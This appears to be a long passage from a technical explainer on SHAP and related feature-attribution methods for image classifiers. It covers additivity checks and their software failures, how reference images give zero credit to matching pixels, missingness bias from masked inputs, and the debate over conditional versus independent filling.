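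The cancellation also occurs in Deep SHAP. Centring is linear, so the multipliers handle it exactly. For probabilities, an older copy of SHAP's TensorFlow code splits softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. With the two-player rule for division, the multipliers from any one logit to all the probabilities add up to zero, so each pixel's scores also add up to zero across the classes.

The attributions for a class's centred logit can have a positive total even when the class becomes less probable. If the centred logits of three classes go from 0, 0 and 0 to 1, 3 and −4, the first class's logit rises by 1 while its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.12.

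### What plotting does to the total

Many heatmaps show transformed scores that no longer add up to the output gap. The absolute values of the scores for the four regions of the dog photograph sum to 12.1. Summing the absolute values of individual pixels would give a larger total, because positive and negative pixels within a region would no longer offset each other.

Dividing a map by its largest score gives the strongest region a score of 1 and reduces the dog's total to 10.5/6.8 ≈ 1.5. This keeps the signs and proportions, but readers can't recover the original total without the divisor. A second photograph would have a different divisor, so the same shade of red could mean 6.8 points in one map and 0.1 in the other.

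Software can also raise a false alarm if it adjusts the scores before checking their sum. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a library that explains models of DNA sequences, shows this happening in Captum. DNA scores usually need a correction because each position can hold only one of four letters. Captum applied this correction before the check and reported gaps of between −2.3 and −3.8 for the 20 references. Without the correction, the gaps were about 0.0000002 at most.

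### Operations without a rule

Deep SHAP software looks up a rule for each type of layer. If it finds none, it typically uses the ordinary gradient, which is right for linear operations but generally wrong for others. In a second test, tangermeme computed attributions for an output whose last step multiplied each logit by its own softmax probability. The library had no rule for that step, and the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Adding a rule reduced them to rounding error.

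When two changing values are multiplied, a single gradient can give the wrong total. If a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, ab rises from 2 to 15, a change of 13. Multiplying the changes in a and b by the gradient at the explained image gives 5 · 2 + 3 · 3 = 19, which is 6 too much. Using the gradient at the reference gives 2 · 2 + 1 · 3 = 7, which is 6 too little. Both errors have size Δa · Δb. The two-player rule for products averages the two gradients, which gives 13.

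Software can also fail to apply a rule it has. In PyTorch, libraries usually attach rules to layer objects, so they can miss a direct call such as `torch.exp(x)`, which involves no layer object. Captum's code now has separate rules for many such calls, including exponentials, powers, softmax and matrix products.

These rules matter for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and update each patch's features with a weighted average over all the patches, a step called attention. Both the weights and the features they multiply depend on the image, so attention contains matrix products, separated by a softmax, in which both matrices change between the reference and the image. Under the plain gradient, each product would add errors of the form Δa · Δb. Captum's rule for matrix products instead multiplies the change in each matrix by the average of the other matrix's values at the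 reference and the image.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a patch's features and divides by their standard deviation. For a patch with only two features, this always gives 1 for the larger and −1 for the smaller (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Suppose the features are 3 and 1 for the image and 1 and 3 for the reference. The first output goes from −1 to 1, but tiny changes to the features have no effect in either run, so the gradients are zero and the attributions account for none of the change. Captum has a rule for the reciprocal square root, one step of this calculation. The rule helps only if that step runs as a separate operation, and PyTorch can run all of layer normalisation, or all of attention, as a single call. For a transformer, checking the sum of the attributions is safer than relying on a list of supported operations.

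### Reused layers, in-place layers and training mode

The Rescale rule needs each activation's input from both runs. An in-place layer saves memory by overwriting its input with its output, so software that keeps only a pointer to the input will later read the output instead. For the two-pixel classifier with a black reference, the ReLU's input then appears to change by 1 instead of 3. The multiplier becomes 1 instead of ⅓, and the pixels get attributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 although the output gap is 1.

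Calling one layer object twice can cause the same error, because the values from the second call may replace those from the first. Each ResNet block in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has both problems because it calls a single in-place ReLU object two or three times. Giving every call its own ordinary ReLU fixes both problems and leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged.

Additivity can also fail when a network is left in training mode. Dropout then switches off random units, so two runs on the same image give different outputs. Batch normalisation uses averages over the current batch, so an image's output depends on the references that share its batch. The base value, the scores and f(x) may therefore come from effectively different networks. SHAP's TensorFlow code switches training mode off, and PyTorch users can do so with `model.eval()`.

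### Rounding

Computers round intermediate results, so even a correct calculation leaves a small gap. tangermeme measured this gap for one model in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The gaps were below 2 × 10⁻⁷ on a CPU and reached 9 × 10⁻⁵ on a GPU, probably because a GPU adds numbers in a different order. The attributions looked the same on both. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gaps fell to about 10⁻¹⁶ on both processors.

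These measurements suggest testing an unexplained gap by repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. A gap caused by rounding will almost disappear, while one caused by a missing rule will remain. As a rough guide, the tutorial attributes gaps routinely above 0.01 to a missing rule and gaps of 0.001 or less to rounding. Those figures come from a DNA model, and a classifier with logits in the tens could have larger rounding errors.

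With 16-bit numbers, rounding error alone can exceed 0.01, since neighbouring 16-bit values near 20 are about 0.016 apart. The release notes for SHAP 0.46.0 (June 2024) list a fix for explaining models trained with a mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

### Base values and penalties

Attributions can be correct for one baseline but not add up to the classifier's output when the base value comes from another. With the references (0, 0) and (2, 0), the mean image gave the two-pixel classifier attributions of 0 and 1 and a base value of 0. Adding those attributions to the references' average output, which is 1, gives 2, but the classifier's output is 1. In general, the error is the average output for the references minus the output for their mean image. Hentschel writes that a mean-input baseline "decomposes the wrong gap", meaning that its attributions explain the difference between the classifier's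 output and f(mean input) when the question was about the difference from the average output.

Some Kernel SHAP software applies a sparsity penalty that sets small attributions to zero. Depending on how the program applies it, the penalty can also make the attributions sum to the wrong total. Suppose a linear classifier gives two regions exact attributions of 0.9 and 0.1, and the penalty shrinks each by 0.1. If the program reports the shrunken values, 0.8 and 0, they sum to 0.8 instead of 1. If it uses the penalty only to choose regions and then refits the chosen ones under the constraint on the total, the first region gets 1 and the second gets 0. The sum is then correct, but the first region's attribution includes the 0.1 that belongs to the second.

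### SHAP's additivity check

SHAP's DeepExplainer checks the sum by default, through the `check_additivity` setting. In the older TensorFlow code, it subtracts the base value and the attributions from the model's output for each image and class, and stops with an error unless the largest absolute gap is below 0.01. The error message lists rounding and an operation that the software does not fully support as possible causes.

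The same limit of 0.01 applied to every output scale, so its strictness varied. If a logit is 50 points above its base value, a gap of 0.02 is an error of 0.04%, but it still fails. With 1,000 classes and probabilities as the output, many classes have a base value near 0.001. The map for such a class might need to add up to −0.001, and it would pass with any sum between about −0.011 and 0.009. Dividing the gap by f(x) minus the base value gives a better idea of its size, unless that difference is close to zero.

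The check also used attributions already averaged over the background set. If the scores were 0.5 too high for half of the references and 0.5 too low for the rest, the average gap would be zero. Captum and tangermeme can report the gap for each reference separately, which would reveal these errors.

The older code could also reject correct attributions. When `ranked_outputs` limited the explanation to the highest-scoring classes, the check compared the top-ranked class's attributions with the output for the first class in the network's list, which is usually a different class.

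SHAP's developers have since changed the checks. The release notes for version 0.47.1, from March 2025, list a fix for "tight tolerances" and another for a false failure caused by integer overflow, but do not specify which explainers were affected. Readers who need the exact limit can find it in their installed version.

Warnings about unrecognised layers appear before the additivity check and do little to predict whether it will fail. In the forum post *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reported that SHAP did not recognise two layers, Flatten and AdaptiveMaxPool2d, and then stopped with an error during PyTorch's gradient calculation. Flatten only rearranges numbers into a list, so the ordinary gradient is correct for it. AdaptiveMaxPool2d is a form of max pooling, for which the gradient can give the wrong total. SHAP added support for PyTorch's Identity layer, which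 returns its input unchanged, in version 0.48.0 and for Flatten in version 0.49.0. Those additions remove harmless warnings, but a nonlinear layer still needs a rule other than the ordinary gradient.

Users can also switch the check off by setting `check_additivity=False`. This removes the error but leaves the scores unchanged, so the user no longer learns whether the gap was 0.011 or 5. The developers of another project did this in some of their tests, according to a GitHub issue, which warns that the SHAP values may then be inaccurate. If the check fails, one can temporarily switch it off to get the scores, compute the gap by hand and publish it with the map.

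A map with the wrong total can still look convincing. tangermeme compared maps for a strong and a weak version of a short DNA pattern, before and after adding the missing rule. For the strong pattern, both maps highlighted the same letters, though with different scores. For the weak pattern, the first map highlighted the letters clearly, but the highlighting disappeared in the corrected map. In a photograph, a faint patch of red could also come entirely from a missing rule. Captum gave no warning in this test because it reports the error in the total only on request. Its newer rules for products and softmax may have fixed this case, but an unsupported operation elsewhere could still go unnoticed.

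### Different divisions of the same total

A passed check means that the scores add up to the right number, within the tolerance. For the dog photograph, the check is one equation in 150,528 scores, so giving all 10.5 points to a single pixel in the corner would satisfy it.

The rule that tangermeme added has a similar weakness. Each output of that layer is a logit multiplied by its softmax probability, which depends on all the logits, but the rule credits the whole change in each product to its own logit. It closed the gaps, but the shares are not the Shapley values of that step.

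Game theory also offers divisions that follow a different principle from the Shapley value's. One is the least core, which Nagarajan and colleagues apply to image classifiers. Let yᵢ be player i's share and y(S) the sum of the shares in coalition S. The least core consists of the divisions that solve

$$\min_{y,\;\varepsilon\ge 0}\ \varepsilon \quad\text{subject to}\quad y(N)=v(N),\qquad y(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S$$

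Ideally, every coalition would receive at least the value it produces on its own. Often no division achieves this, so the least core allows the smallest shortfall ε that makes a division possible.

As the paper defines them, these shares add up to v(N), the full logit, whereas Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅). The constraint also applies to the empty coalition, which receives nothing, so a base value of 3 would force ε to be at least 3. Subtracting the base value from every v(S) first avoids both problems, and the two methods then divide the same total.

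A small example shows how they can disagree. A classifier scores an image for "cat", and the players are the cat's face, its body and a red marker that someone has added to the picture:

| Parts kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| face | 2 |
| body | 2 |
| marker | 3 |
| face and body | 10 |
| face and marker | 5 |
| body and marker | 5 |
| all three | 7 |

The marker adds 3 unless the face and body are both already present, in which case it subtracts 3. It arrives last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is ⅔ · 3 − ⅓ · 3 = 1, and the face and body get 3 each. In the least core, the marker must get at least 3 − ε because it produces 3 alone. The face and body together must get at least 10 − ε of the total of 7, which leaves at most ε − 3 for the marker. The smallest ε that satisfies both conditions is 3, which gives the marker 0.

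The face and body then share the 7 points, and any split that gives each of them at least 2 is in the least core. To pick one, the egalitarian least core takes the split with the smallest sum of squares, which is 3.5 each. Both (3, 3, 1) and (3.5, 3.5, 0) pass the additivity check, but only the first gives the marker credit for "cat". Whether the marker should get credit depends on whether one cares about its effect on partial images or only on the complete image.

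Nagarajan and colleagues call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the complete image lowers the class's logit. In one of their examples, a photograph of a stove with a fire, adding the fire to a masked version of the image reduced the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's total attribution was 3.60 with Shapley values and 0.85 with the least core. The researchers selected this and other regions because their effect changed from positive to negative as more of the image appeared, so the example does not show how common such regions are.

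They also trained a network on images of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog image and 30% of the cat images. For most of 100 cat images, Shapley values gave the marker more credit than the least core did. This agrees with their theorem, which gives conditions under which the least core must give a distractor less credit than Shapley values do, but it does not test the theorem directly. The proof relies on the constraint for the coalition that lacks only the marker. They divided each image into 64 patches and used 6,400 random coalitions, each containing about half the patches, plus the empty and full ones, so that coalition was almost certainly left out. An experiment with 14 regions could include every coalition and avoid this problem.

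## Why pixels that match the reference get no credit

A map can pass the additivity check and still give no credit to pixels that the classifier depends on. Any pixel that has the same value in the explained image and the reference image gets no credit.

Take a single reference image r and a pixel i with xᵢ = rᵢ. In a mixed image, pixel i comes either from x or from r, but here the two supply the same value. The mixed image for S ∪ {i} is therefore identical to the one for S, and so is the classifier's output:

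$$x_i = r_i \;\Rightarrow\; v_r(S\cup\{i\}) - v_r(S) = 0 \ \text{ for every } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

This holds for any classifier. Every mixed image has the same value at pixel i, so the coalition values never reflect f's response to a change in that pixel, however strong that response is.

Deep SHAP gives zero too, however large the pixel's multiplier, because its last step multiplies that by xᵢ − rᵢ.

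### A crow against the sky

Suppose a classifier for "crow" looks at two pixels, one on the bird (x₁) and one on the sky behind it (x₂). Intensities again run from 0 for black to 2 for white, and the logit is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂(2 − x₁),

which is highest for a dark bird against a bright sky. The explained image is (0, 2), with an output of 4. Three plain references give three different explanations:

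| Pixels kept | Black reference (0, 0) | White reference (2, 2) | Grey reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| crow | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| sky | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **φ for the crow** | 0 | 4 | 1½ |
| **φ for the sky** | 4 | 0 | 1½ |

With the black reference, the sky gets all the credit, although a white sky behind a white bird would give an output of 0. With the white reference, the crow gets all of it. Deep SHAP's rule for products gives the same scores in all three cases, and every column adds up to f(x) minus its base value. The additivity check can't detect the problem because the black reference already contains the crow's black pixel, so every coalition value includes that pixel's effect.

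In a colour photograph, the argument applies to each channel separately. A pure red pixel has no green or blue, so with a black reference its green and blue scores are zero, even if the classifier depends on the absence of green.

Pixels that nearly match the reference usually get little credit. In a linear model, the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) shrinks steadily as the pixel approaches the reference. In a network, no marginal contribution can exceed the difference xᵢ − rᵢ times the output's steepest slope with respect to that pixel. With a black reference, a very dark grey pixel can therefore get substantial credit only if the output is very sensitive to it.

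A superpixel is certain to get zero only if all its pixels match the reference. The Partition explainer can give credit to a single matching pixel, because it divides a block's score equally among its pixels. With a black reference, a black pixel that shares a block with bright ones gets the same score as they do. That score depends on where the explainer stopped splitting the image and isn't evidence that the black pixel mattered.

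### What a background set changes

When attributions are averaged over a background set, references that match the explained image at pixel i contribute zero to that pixel's average. If 30 of 100 references are black at a pixel where the crow is black, that pixel's average attribution is 70% of its average over the other 70 references. For the two-pixel crow, averaging over the black and white references gives each pixel an attribution of 2.

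A pixel is therefore certain to get zero credit only if every reference matches it. This still happens in some data sets, such as images of centred handwritten digits. The corners are black in practically every image, so they get no credit against any sample of such images.

With a linear classifier, averaging gives a black pixel credit but can also leave a pixel of average brightness with none. In the earlier linear example, the mid-grey pixel scored +2 against black and −2 against white, which average to zero. In a deep network the two scores may not cancel, but they still can, even with a background set.

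### Dark objects in CIFAR-10

In their 2021 paper on Deep SHAP, Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in a trained network. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and it reached 75.56% accuracy on the test images. They then chose three images with black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. For each image, they used Deep SHAP to explain the probability of the correct class twice, first with one black reference and then with 1,000 random training images as references.

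To compare the maps, they took the absolute value of each attribution and combined the three colour channels. They then sorted the pixels into ten bands by brightness and added up the attributions in each band. Dark pixels, which were common in all three images, received very little of the total with the black reference but a large share with the 1,000 training images. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with integrated gradients and with IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

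With a black reference, black pixels get exactly zero attribution in any network, trained or untrained, so the first half of this result was inevitable. The experiment mainly shows that the effect is large enough to matter in images with black objects.

The second half is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call the maps from the black reference biased and the others more sensible, but they had no independent measure of how much credit the dark pixels deserved. Although the objects were black, the network might have recognised them by an outline, or by the grass around the horse, rather than by their black parts. The number of dark pixels does not determine their share of the credit either, since a classifier can ignore most of an image.

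The 1,000 references may also favour dark pixels for a reason unrelated to the network. If the background intensities at some position are spread evenly from 0 to 2, a black pixel differs from them by 1 on average. A mid-grey pixel differs by only ½, and its positive and negative differences cancel. Deep SHAP multiplies the network's multipliers by these differences, so very dark and very bright pixels have an advantage over grey ones even when the multipliers are the same for all of them.

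Three hand-picked images also can't show how often the choice of reference changes an explanation, and the absolute values don't show whether the dark pixels raised or lowered the probability. The experiment is good evidence that a single black reference can leave dark pixels out of an explanation, but much weaker evidence that the background set gave them the right amount of credit.

### References compared on ImageNet photographs

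Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee studied the same problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using Inception V4, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes with over 80% accuracy. They tested integrated gradients, which changes the reference gradually into the explained image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i^{IG} = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r+\alpha(x-r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

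The factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero for pixels that match the reference, so they get no attribution here too. In one photograph, the map for "killer whale" with a black reference left out the black parts of the whale. Changing the reference to another solid colour moved the problem to pixels of that colour.

Some of the alternatives they compared avoid matching the image better than others. Moving every intensity as far as possible changes each pixel by at least half the range. Blurring is much less effective for a whale, because the middle of a large black flank stays black. For noise and training photographs, they averaged over many references, a variant called expected gradients.

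They also compared the references numerically on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. For each reference, they ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones with either mean or blurred values, and recorded how far the logit for the correct class fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the result depends partly on the removal method.

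In a second test, the researchers removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. The researchers suggest this is because the main object is usually near the middle of the photograph, where a random map's centre of mass also lies.

Neither test isolates the zero-credit effect, because in many of the 1,000 photographs nothing important is black. The number of samples may also have influenced the ranking. Each method used 500, but averages over many references need more samples to converge than a single constant reference does. The article does not name a best reference, and its measurements do not cover Deep SHAP.

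Another of the article's examples comes closer to having a known answer. It uses digit images altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the class. For digit y, the intensity is 255 · y/9, so the patch is white for a 9 and black for a 0. Removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied on it heavily. The article's attributions, which use training images as references, highlight the patch. With a black reference, the formula would give the patch no credit in any image of a 0, even though its brightness encodes the class there just as it does in an image of a 9.

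### Shifting the inputs

Whether a pixel matches the reference can depend on how a program stores the image. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and took intensities from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every intensity, so black was −1 and white was 0. They gave it the same weights and adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks produced the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy.

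Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should not change if the outputs stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. Plain gradients met it, but integrated gradients with a reference of zeros did not, because zero is black in the first network's data and white in the second's. When the reference was instead the lowest intensity in each data set, 0 for the first network and −1 for the second, the two networks' maps were identical.

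The earlier linear model of height, weight and gender had the same problem with a reference of zeros when the coding of gender changed.

Next, they added a checkered pattern instead of a constant to every digit and again adjusted the first layer to cancel it. Integrated gradients now failed with the black reference as well, and the pattern appeared in the maps. In another version, they designed the shift so that a hand-drawn cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

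The failure comes from shifting the input but not the reference, which changes the comparison the map represents. Let m be the added picture, f₁ the first network and f₂ the second, so that f₂(z) = f₁(z − m) for any input z. Explaining f₂ at the shifted image x + m with an unshifted reference r involves mixed images, which take some pixels from x + m and the rest from r. Subtracting m from each gives the mixed images for f₁, with x as the explained image and r − m as the reference. The map therefore compares the digit with a reference that contains a negative of the cat. Moving the reference to r + m restores the original comparison, and both exact Shapley values and Deep SHAP then give the same attributions for the two networks.

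Kindermans and colleagues' "black" reference did not move in this way. It was a uniform image at the lowest intensity, which equals the shifted black image when the shift is a constant but not when the shift is an image of a cat. Background sets avoid the problem if they consist of training images that have gone through the same preprocessing as the explained image, because both then contain the shift.

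So the experiment shows how easily a reference of zeros can represent something its user never intended, not that methods with a reference are unreliable in general. If preprocessing has subtracted the average colour, for instance, pixels of average colour get no credit against zeros, and a black object may get a lot.

### The defence of a blank reference

The simplest defence is that a reference is meant to give matching pixels zero credit. If black stands for "nothing there", a black pixel adds nothing, and an explanation should not mark it as important. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the original paper on integrated gradients acknowledged this effect, which is central to what a baseline means.

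The defence depends on the reference value having no other meaning. The article's counterexample is a medical model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, but with a reference of zero it would get no credit for the patient's predicted risk. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) attributes the general point to Ancona and colleagues: a reference has to consist of valid input values, so a network cannot distinguish a placeholder from an ordinary input with the same value.

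A black reference is easiest to defend for handwritten digits, where black is the absence of ink. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) note that setting pixels to zero changes nothing in the black background of a digit image. They contrast this with a small colour photograph of a skunk from CIFAR-100. Setting either of two pixels to the reference value changed the prediction from "skunk" to "mouse", but setting both changed it back. They suggest that a single black pixel looked like an eye in the skunk's fur. This is only one image, the explanation is a guess, and they report that zeros and mean values gave similar results overall. Still, the example shows that a black pixel in a photograph can add evidence for a class.

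Even for digits, the absence of ink can be evidence, as in the empty centre of a 0. When Chen and colleagues used 100 random digit images as the reference to explain a model that recognises zeros, the centre received credit along with the stroke around it. They note that a blank reference would not have revealed this. Such a reference gives all the credit to the ink, including any credit that depends on the centre being empty. This is a reasonable account of which strokes produced the score, but it poorly explains why the model chose 0 over 8, since only an 8 has ink in the middle.

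Picard and colleagues got confident predictions from images made only of fill, using a ResNet50V2 trained on ImageNet. This counts against another argument for blank images, that they are a neutral starting point because they contain little evidence for any class. The main text reports confident predictions for "most" of the fills and the appendix for "some" of the eight tested, so the result is clear for blank images as a group but less so for any one colour. You can check whether a particular black or grey image is neutral with one run of the classifier.

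A reference that passes that check still gives no credit to the pixels that match it, because a matching pixel's attribution is zero whatever the classifier outputs for the reference. In the crow example, the classifier output 0 for both the black and white references, so they were equally neutral, yet the black reference gave all the credit to the sky and the white reference gave it all to the crow.

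Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral reference should lie on the decision boundary, where the network gives the competing classes equal scores. But they acknowledge that references that are neutral for the network can produce very different attributions. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they do not show how much this matters for photographs.

Other recent work mostly repeats the warning without measuring how credit varies with brightness. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) states that black, white, blurred and random references often give inconsistent explanations, and that averaging over several reduces sensitivity to the choice of reference. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of microscope slides, avoids a reference of zeros because it may have an unintended meaning. The method's inputs are lists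 of numbers that summarise patches of the slide, so a zero doesn't correspond to a visible colour.

Neither paper repeats the CIFAR-10 brightness comparison on a newer image model. The zero attribution follows from the formula for any network, so it needs no new experiment. However, these studies don't measure how often a current classifier relies on pixels that match a common reference. One could estimate this by recolouring dark objects in many photographs and recording how much the logits change, although a large change might also mean that the new colour was misleading.

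## Mixed images the classifier was never trained on

Filling missing pixels from training photographs means that fewer pixels match the reference, but it also makes the mixed images stranger. Suppose the explained image shows a dog on a lawn, the reference is a photograph of a street, and the two players are the dog's head and everything else. One coalition then pastes the dog's head onto the street, with a hard edge around it and no body below. The logits for "dog" might be:

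| Parts kept | Image | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| none | street | 1 |
| head | dog's head pasted onto the street | 4 |
| the rest | dog on the lawn, with a patch of street for a head | 7 |
| both | dog on the lawn | 12 |

The head gets ½(4 − 1) + ½(12 − 7) = 4, and the rest gets ½(7 − 1) + ½(12 − 4) = 7.

The logit in the second row may be only 4 because a head without a body is weak evidence for "dog", or because the classifier, which never saw a pasted head in training, responded to the hard edge. If the edge lowered the logit from 9 to 4, then without it the head would have scored 6½ and the rest 4½, which reverses their order. Both pairs of scores add up to 11, so both pass the additivity check.

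*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels "dog". With a black fill, the explanation of a real dog photograph then partly reflects this quirk. (Images that could plausibly come from the training data are called on-manifold, and images that could not are called off-manifold.)

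Some of these effects cancel. If both mixed images in the table had lost 5 points because of their edges, the scores would still be 4 and 7. An effect on the logit that depends only on how many regions are missing adds the same amount to every region's score, and that amount is zero if the effect is absent from both whole images. This follows from Shapley's additivity axiom, because we can treat the effect as a separate game in which all the players are interchangeable. The ranking of regions changes only if the effect depends on which regions are missing, as when one edge looks like a fence.

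### Whole images and mixed images

Unlike Kernel SHAP and the Partition explainer, Deep SHAP never runs the classifier on mixed images. But the classifier's outputs on mixed images define the Shapley values that Deep SHAP approximates, so the criticism still applies to those values.

A two-pixel network shows the difference. Take the earlier data set in which half of the images are black, (0, 0), and half are uniform grey, (1, 1), and let the classifier be

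f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 20 · max(0, x₁ − x₂ − ½).

The ReLU detects seams by switching on only when pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2 by more than ½. This never happens in the data, so the output for every real image is x₁. The mixed image (1, 0) has an output of 11. With both images in the background set, the coalition values for the grey image are ½ with neither pixel, 6 with pixel 1 alone, ½ with pixel 2 alone and 1 with both. The exact Shapley values are therefore 3 for pixel 1 and −2½ for pixel 2. In Deep SHAP's runs the ReLU is always off, so nothing passes back through it, and the scores are ½ for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2.

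Deep SHAP's scores look more sensible here, but this isn't reliable. If the network instead computed the second term as the product 10x₁(1 − x₂), all four images would have the same outputs, but Deep SHAP's rule for products would give scores of 3 and −2½. Deep SHAP would still never run the network on (1, 0).

### Missingness bias in trained networks

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how much fills distort the predictions of real networks, an effect they call missingness bias. They cut 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the patches. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but left them out of the input for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A transformer can work without the missing patches because it turns each patch into a token, a list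 of numbers that also records the patch's position, and can process any number of tokens.

As the researchers blacked out more patches, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predicted label often changed even when they removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly irrelevant to the photograph. The transformer kept its original label much longer, and when it did change, the new label was usually related to the old one.

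The ResNet results were similar when the fill was the average colour or random colours, and when the missing parts were superpixels. The bias was weaker with blur and with very large patches. Painting patches black biased the transformer much less than the ResNet, though more than leaving them out did. The transformer's advantage therefore comes partly from the network itself and not only from leaving patches out.

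SHAP often evaluates the classifier on images with this much masking. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so when regions are equal in size, about three quarters of the comparisons behind a region's score have more than a quarter of the image missing.

However, a changed label doesn't show by itself that the Shapley values are wrong. SHAP attributes the logit of one class, and the label can change because another class's logit rose. If the drift towards "crossword puzzle" depended only on the number of black patches, it would also leave the ranking of regions unchanged.

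Jain and colleagues' experiment with LIME comes closer to testing attributions because LIME, like SHAP, explained one class's logit. They explained each photograph once with each of eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for every pair of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones would. Some disagreement is expected because each colour is a different reference, but agreement near chance suggests a more serious problem. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but this isn't evidence of their quality because its patches were dropped, which involves no fill colour. The experiment did not include Kernel SHAP.

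None of these fills came from other photographs, as fills from a background set would. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) tested such fills, among other methods, in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They removed random patches from everyday photographs and bone X-rays and measured how far a transformer's class probabilities moved from those for the full image. Most methods changed the probabilities only slightly when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but the probabilities moved much further when more were missing, whether the researchers filled the gaps with zeros, filled them with random patches from the data set, or made the network ignore them. Some change is inevitable because information is lost, but part of it was avoidable, since the probabilities moved less in networks fine-tuned on partial images.

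The drift in probabilities that Covert and colleagues measured qualifies Jain and colleagues' conclusion that vision transformers need no retraining if their patches are dropped. Jain and colleagues looked mainly at predicted labels, which can stay the same while the probabilities change. SHAP uses the numerical outputs, so the drift matters more for it.

More recently, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) found the bias in a transformer that classified medical images. In one brain scan, blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the scans, predictions shifted towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

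They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If p_c is the share of complete images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of masked images, the bias is

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a classifier labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, D is about 0.37.

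This measure can also penalise a classifier for responding correctly to missing information. If 60% of scans are healthy and the masks hide almost everything, the best guess for every scan is "healthy", so the share of "healthy" predictions rises from 60% to 100% without any distortion. The single scan with its tumour fully visible is clearer evidence of a fault, though it does not show how common the fault is.

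Simple fills remain common despite these findings. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method based on Kernel SHAP that scores nested shapes in an image, fills missing shapes with mid-grey. Nagarajan and colleagues also use a fixed fill.

### Conditional or independent filling

An obvious response is conditional filling, which fills the gaps by averaging only over images that match the kept pixels. SHAP's background sets use independent filling instead. Researchers disagree about which gives the better explanation, even when they can compute both exactly.

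Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example with two inputs that are always equal. In terms of pixels, half of the images are again (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and the classifier outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For the grey image, the coalition values are:

| Pixels kept | Conditional | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| pixel 1 | 1 | 1 |
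| pixel 2 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **φ₁** | ¼ | ½ |
| **φ₂** | ¼ | 0 |

The fills differ only in the third row, where a grey pixel 2 implies a grey pixel 1 under conditional filling. Pixel 2 therefore gets half the credit, although the classifier does not use it. Independent filling gives pixel 2 no credit, but it has to include the image (0, 1) to do so, and that image never occurs in the data.

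Janzing and colleagues base their case for independent filling on causation. Observing that pixel 2 is grey tells us something about pixel 1, but setting pixel 2 to grey in the classifier's input leaves pixel 1 as it was. The classifier's output depends on its inputs, whatever the relations between the objects in the photograph, so they argue that an explanation should set the kept pixels and draw the others from their usual distribution. Written with the do-operator, which marks a value as set and not merely observed, the value function is

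$$v(S) = E[f(x)\mid do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S,\, z_{\bar S})]$$

where z is a random image from the data. The right-hand side is independent filling. Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct definition, not just an approximation, and object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite side. They argue that two models with the same outputs for all realistic data should get the same explanation. Conditional filling guarantees this, because it never uses any other data. Compare three classifiers that give identical outputs for both real images:

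| Classifier | Conditional, φ₁ and φ₂ | Independent, φ₁ and φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| x₂ | ¼, ¼ | 0, ½ |
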